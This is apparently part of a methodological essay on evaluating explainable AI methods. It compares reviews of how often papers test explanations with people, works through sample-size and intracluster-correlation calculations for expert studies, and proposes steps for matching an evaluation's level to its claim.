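Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers. The papers came from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024. According to the model, 56% claimed to test fidelity, 11% claimed to include a user study and 4% claimed to simulate one. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The implied error rate of 12% is about as large as the share of papers said to include a user study, and 25 checks give little evidence of the model's accuracy on any single question.

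In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A narrower search for phrases such as "user evaluation" left 253, of which 16 were off topic. The researchers read the other 237 and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

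| Review | Papers in the total | How the reviewers found studies with people | Share with such studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | Read the main text of every paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability | Asked a language model about every paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with certain terms in the title or abstract | Searched titles and abstracts, then read the matches | 0.7% |

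The search method probably explains most of the gap between 0.7% and the other figures. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" just before words such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but not "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would therefore have counted as having none. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, did search for that phrase and found 220 papers with user studies published by July 2022, so 128 is too low. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine studies in every ten, the true share would be only 7%.

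The percentages are also based on different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, where readers might expect a test. The Scopus total includes papers that only apply or discuss existing methods. The 617 conference papers include many about the internal workings of neural networks, whose authors may not claim to help any particular user. So we can't read the fall from 22% to 11% as a decline over time.

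The share of papers with user studies also varies by venue. It was 19% to 20% when Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their method to two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing. They note that such studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not cover. A reasonable estimate is that between one in ten and one in five machine learning papers test explanations with people, and far fewer test them with experts.

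### What practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, about 71% of whom worked in academia. Half intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, but only four of the 34 (11.8%) had run a user study.

Respondents most often checked whether an explanation was correct by comparing it with expert knowledge (44.1%), which tests plausibility more than fidelity. Some used sanity checks suited to their subject (38.2%) or a quantitative measure (35.3%). Of the 23.5% who did not check at all, most assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Although 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 76.5% said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

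Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners ignore computed measures because nobody has shown that the measures matter for real work. The survey had no question about this, and a lack of time or convenient software could also be the reason. Respondents who didn't know how to check an explanation may never have come across the measures.

### What each level costs

| | Functionally-grounded | Human-grounded | Application-grounded |
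| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Programming and computing | Payments to participants, plus the design of a task | Experts' time, plus access to their data and software |
| Time | Short, once the code exists | Longer, because of pilots and recruitment | Longest, because the study must fit around experts' work |
| Ethical approval | Not usually needed | Usually needed | Usually needed, with more safeguards if decisions affect real people |
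| Control over causes | High: the evaluator can change one thing and rerun the test | Fairly high: the evaluator chooses the cases and the display | Lower: habits, workload and incentives also affect results |
| Realism | No user, though the model and data can be real | Often low | High if the task, cases and measure of success match the job |
| Generality | Covers many models and data sets, but says little about people | Can reveal general facts about how people read explanations | Often limited to one task and one group of users |
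| Repeatability | Exact, given the same code and settings | Good, because new participants are easy to find | Poor, because experts are few and remember cases |

Some of the work these evaluations require is easy to underestimate. Amarasinghe and colleagues needed each fraud analyst to review more than 1,100 payments. The seven arms took about 45 hours of reviewing, or 15 hours per analyst, excluding the ten minutes the researchers added whenever an analyst passed a payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also had to obtain the shop's data, reproduce its screens and work out what each kind of mistake cost.

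Paying lay participants is cheaper than paying experts, but Nauta and colleagues cite critics who object that sites such as Mechanical Turk are largely unregulated and pay workers poorly. People also tend to favour explanations that seem plausible, so a computed measure may be both a better and a cheaper way to test a claim about fidelity.

Testing with people too early can also do harm. Nauta and colleagues cite Greenberg and Buxton's warning, from research on software design, that early user tests can eliminate creative ideas or promote poor ones. An early version of a good explanation might fail because of an awkward interface that its designers would later have fixed.

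### How many experts a study needs

Suppose a model's predictions alone allow experts to decide correctly in 80% of cases, and a researcher hopes that an explanation will raise this to 85%. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (called 80% power) with a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each arm would be:

decisions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

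Here p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.85. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% threshold and the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 decisions per arm.

But decisions by the same expert are not independent, because some experts are better than others. Fifty decisions by one person therefore reveal less about experts in general than one decision by each of fifty people. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for this:

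design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the number of decisions per expert. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how strongly decisions by the same expert resemble each other. If each expert makes 50 decisions and the ICC is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each arm then needs about 3,100 decisions from 63 experts, so a comparison of two arms takes 126 experts.

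With an average accuracy of 80%, an ICC of 0.05 means that experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Even smaller correlations matter when groups are large. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in a large cluster randomized vaccine trial in schools* gives a worked example with 50 pupils per school, in which an ICC of 0.008 raises the number of pupils needed in each trial arm from 4,644 to 6,465.

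The right ICC for experts using explanations is uncertain. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a range of 0 to 0.20 for most values. These figures describe people in the same group, not repeated decisions by one person, so it would be better to estimate the ICC from a pilot study. In the example, an ICC of 0.01 would require 27 experts per arm, and 0.10 would require 107.

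Asking each expert to make more decisions only slightly reduces the number of experts needed. With 200 decisions each instead of 50, the study would still need 50 experts per arm, and it would need at least 45 however many decisions each expert made. The size of the improvement matters much more, and 14 experts per arm would be enough to detect a rise from 80% to 90%.

A within-person design, in which every expert works both with and without the explanation, can reduce the number of experts needed. Each expert's general skill then affects both arms equally and cancels out in the comparison. Each arm needs 900 × (1 − 0.05), or 855 decisions. If each expert still makes 50 decisions, 25 in each arm, the study needs 35 experts instead of 126.

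This calculation assumes that the explanation helps every expert equally. But it may help some and hinder others, as in the 2025 melanoma study, and the researcher then needs more experts to estimate the average effect. Half the experts should also start with the explanation and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also used a within-person design, but their 500 payments per arm are well below 855, so they could easily have missed a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. The company could learn more about its own three analysts by giving them more payments to review, but no number of payments would show how fraud analysts elsewhere respond.

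Preference studies can be smaller, since each person can compare several versions. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) calculates that about 37 people who each rate four versions of a system are enough to detect weak agreement about which is best. This is one reason questionnaires are tempting, but the result is still about what people like.

### Choosing a level

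The rule that an evaluation should match its claim leaves open how to find the matching level. An evaluator can do so in four steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that some result would show it to be false.
2. Name the user and the task.
3. Choose the cheapest level at which the claim could fail.
4. Move to a more realistic level as the consequences of being wrong grow.

The first step rules out vague claims such as "helps trust", an example from Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for explainability papers. The checklist also calls for testing with users in the intended setting, or a validated proxy where that is impossible. The four steps are less demanding because they require user testing only for claims about users.

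The third step requires some care because a bad score at a less expensive level does not always refute a claim about a more expensive one. An unfaithful explanation can still improve decisions, so a poor fidelity score would not show that a panel fails to reduce fraud. The score might still be a good reason to reject the panel, for instance if the shop also has to give customers the true reasons for a decision.

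Functionally-grounded evaluation is enough if a researcher claims that a new algorithm computes SHAP scores ten times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. The researcher can time the old and new algorithms on the same computer and compare their scores with exact values, using models small enough for exact values to be computed. A user study would add little, because analysts would see practically the same panel. But if the faster algorithm often changed which six features appeared, the researcher could no longer assume that the panels were equally useful, and would need to narrow the claim or include people in the evaluation.

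Suppose a designer claims that replacing database codes with plain words has made the panel clearer. Counting words can't refute this, because clarity depends on the reader. The cheapest suitable test is human-grounded. The designer could randomly assign lay participants to the old or new panel, keep the scores and features the same, and ask questions with right answers, such as which fact raised the score most. They should record both accuracy and time, since a clearer panel may make people faster without making them more accurate.

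Results from lay participants might mislead the designer here, because professional analysts may already know the codes and read them faster than the plain words. If the panel is for analysts, the designer should repeat the test with some of them before replacing the panel everywhere. The first test may be enough if the panel is for customers whose payments the shop has rejected, since the intended users are then lay people.

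The third claim is that an explanation tool reduces fraud losses. These losses depend on analysts' decisions, so a fidelity score or a quiz can't establish whether the claim is true. The shop needs an application-grounded experiment with its own analysts, the normal share of fraud and a comparison condition that shows the model's score without the explanation. The experiment should measure losses, weighted by the value of each payment, and the time analysts take.

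The shop could first test the tool on past payments, where mistakes do no harm. If the tool did well, the shop could then show analysts the explanation for a random half of live payments. Disputed charges would reveal the frauds that analysts had missed, but the shop would also have to follow up on rejected payments to learn which were honest. A live trial is slower and puts real customers at risk, so it makes sense only after the tool has passed the first test. The shop would need the live trial before relying on the tool for every doubtful payment, because analysts may behave differently when the queue and the money are real.

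### Would more user studies help?

If reviewers demanded a user study from every paper that proposes a method, they would probably get many weak studies. The language model classified 77% of the 617 conference papers (about 475) as proposing new methods. Recruiting 126 experts for each would require almost 60,000 people, so most researchers would run smaller studies instead.

A small study can be misleading. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* cites an earlier finding that the median user study at leading conferences on human-computer interaction has 20 participants. Suppose a researcher splits 20 experts between two arms and gives each expert the same 50 decisions, with an ICC of 0.05. The study would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a true rise from 80% to 85%. An observed rise would have to be almost 9 percentage points to be significant, so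 any study that found a significant rise would exaggerate the benefit. If journals published mainly those studies, readers would think the method works better than it does.

Existing studies have these problems. Of the 220 papers that Peters and Carman examined, 88.2% did not justify their number of participants. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis, the kind of calculation worked through above. Even so, 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Only 5% were presented as preliminary or exploratory, which would have excused a small sample.

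Suh and colleagues found other faults in the 128 human studies they read. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants questions such as whether they thought the system was explainable, or compared the new explanation with one that was obviously worse.

Suh and colleagues nevertheless want more tests with people, and compare untested explanations to drugs sold without clinical trials. The comparison is fair for methods that their creators present as ready to help doctors or pilots. But drug companies also reject most candidates in the laboratory before they recruit any patients, so the comparison equally supports starting with cheap tests that don't involve people. Suh and colleagues accept that some work needs no broad user study, such as research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries that experts can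 check directly.

It would be better to ask researchers to either test their claims about people or stop making them. A paper on a faster algorithm could report speed and accuracy without making claims about its effect on decisions. Researchers could then pool their resources for fewer, larger studies that compare several methods on the same task, using the shared groups of experts that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. This would delay evidence about any single method, and a method that missed the shared study might wait years for a proper test. Its developers could still show it to five analysts to find confusing labels, as long as they reported the result as a pilot and drew no conclusions about whether the explanation improves decisions.
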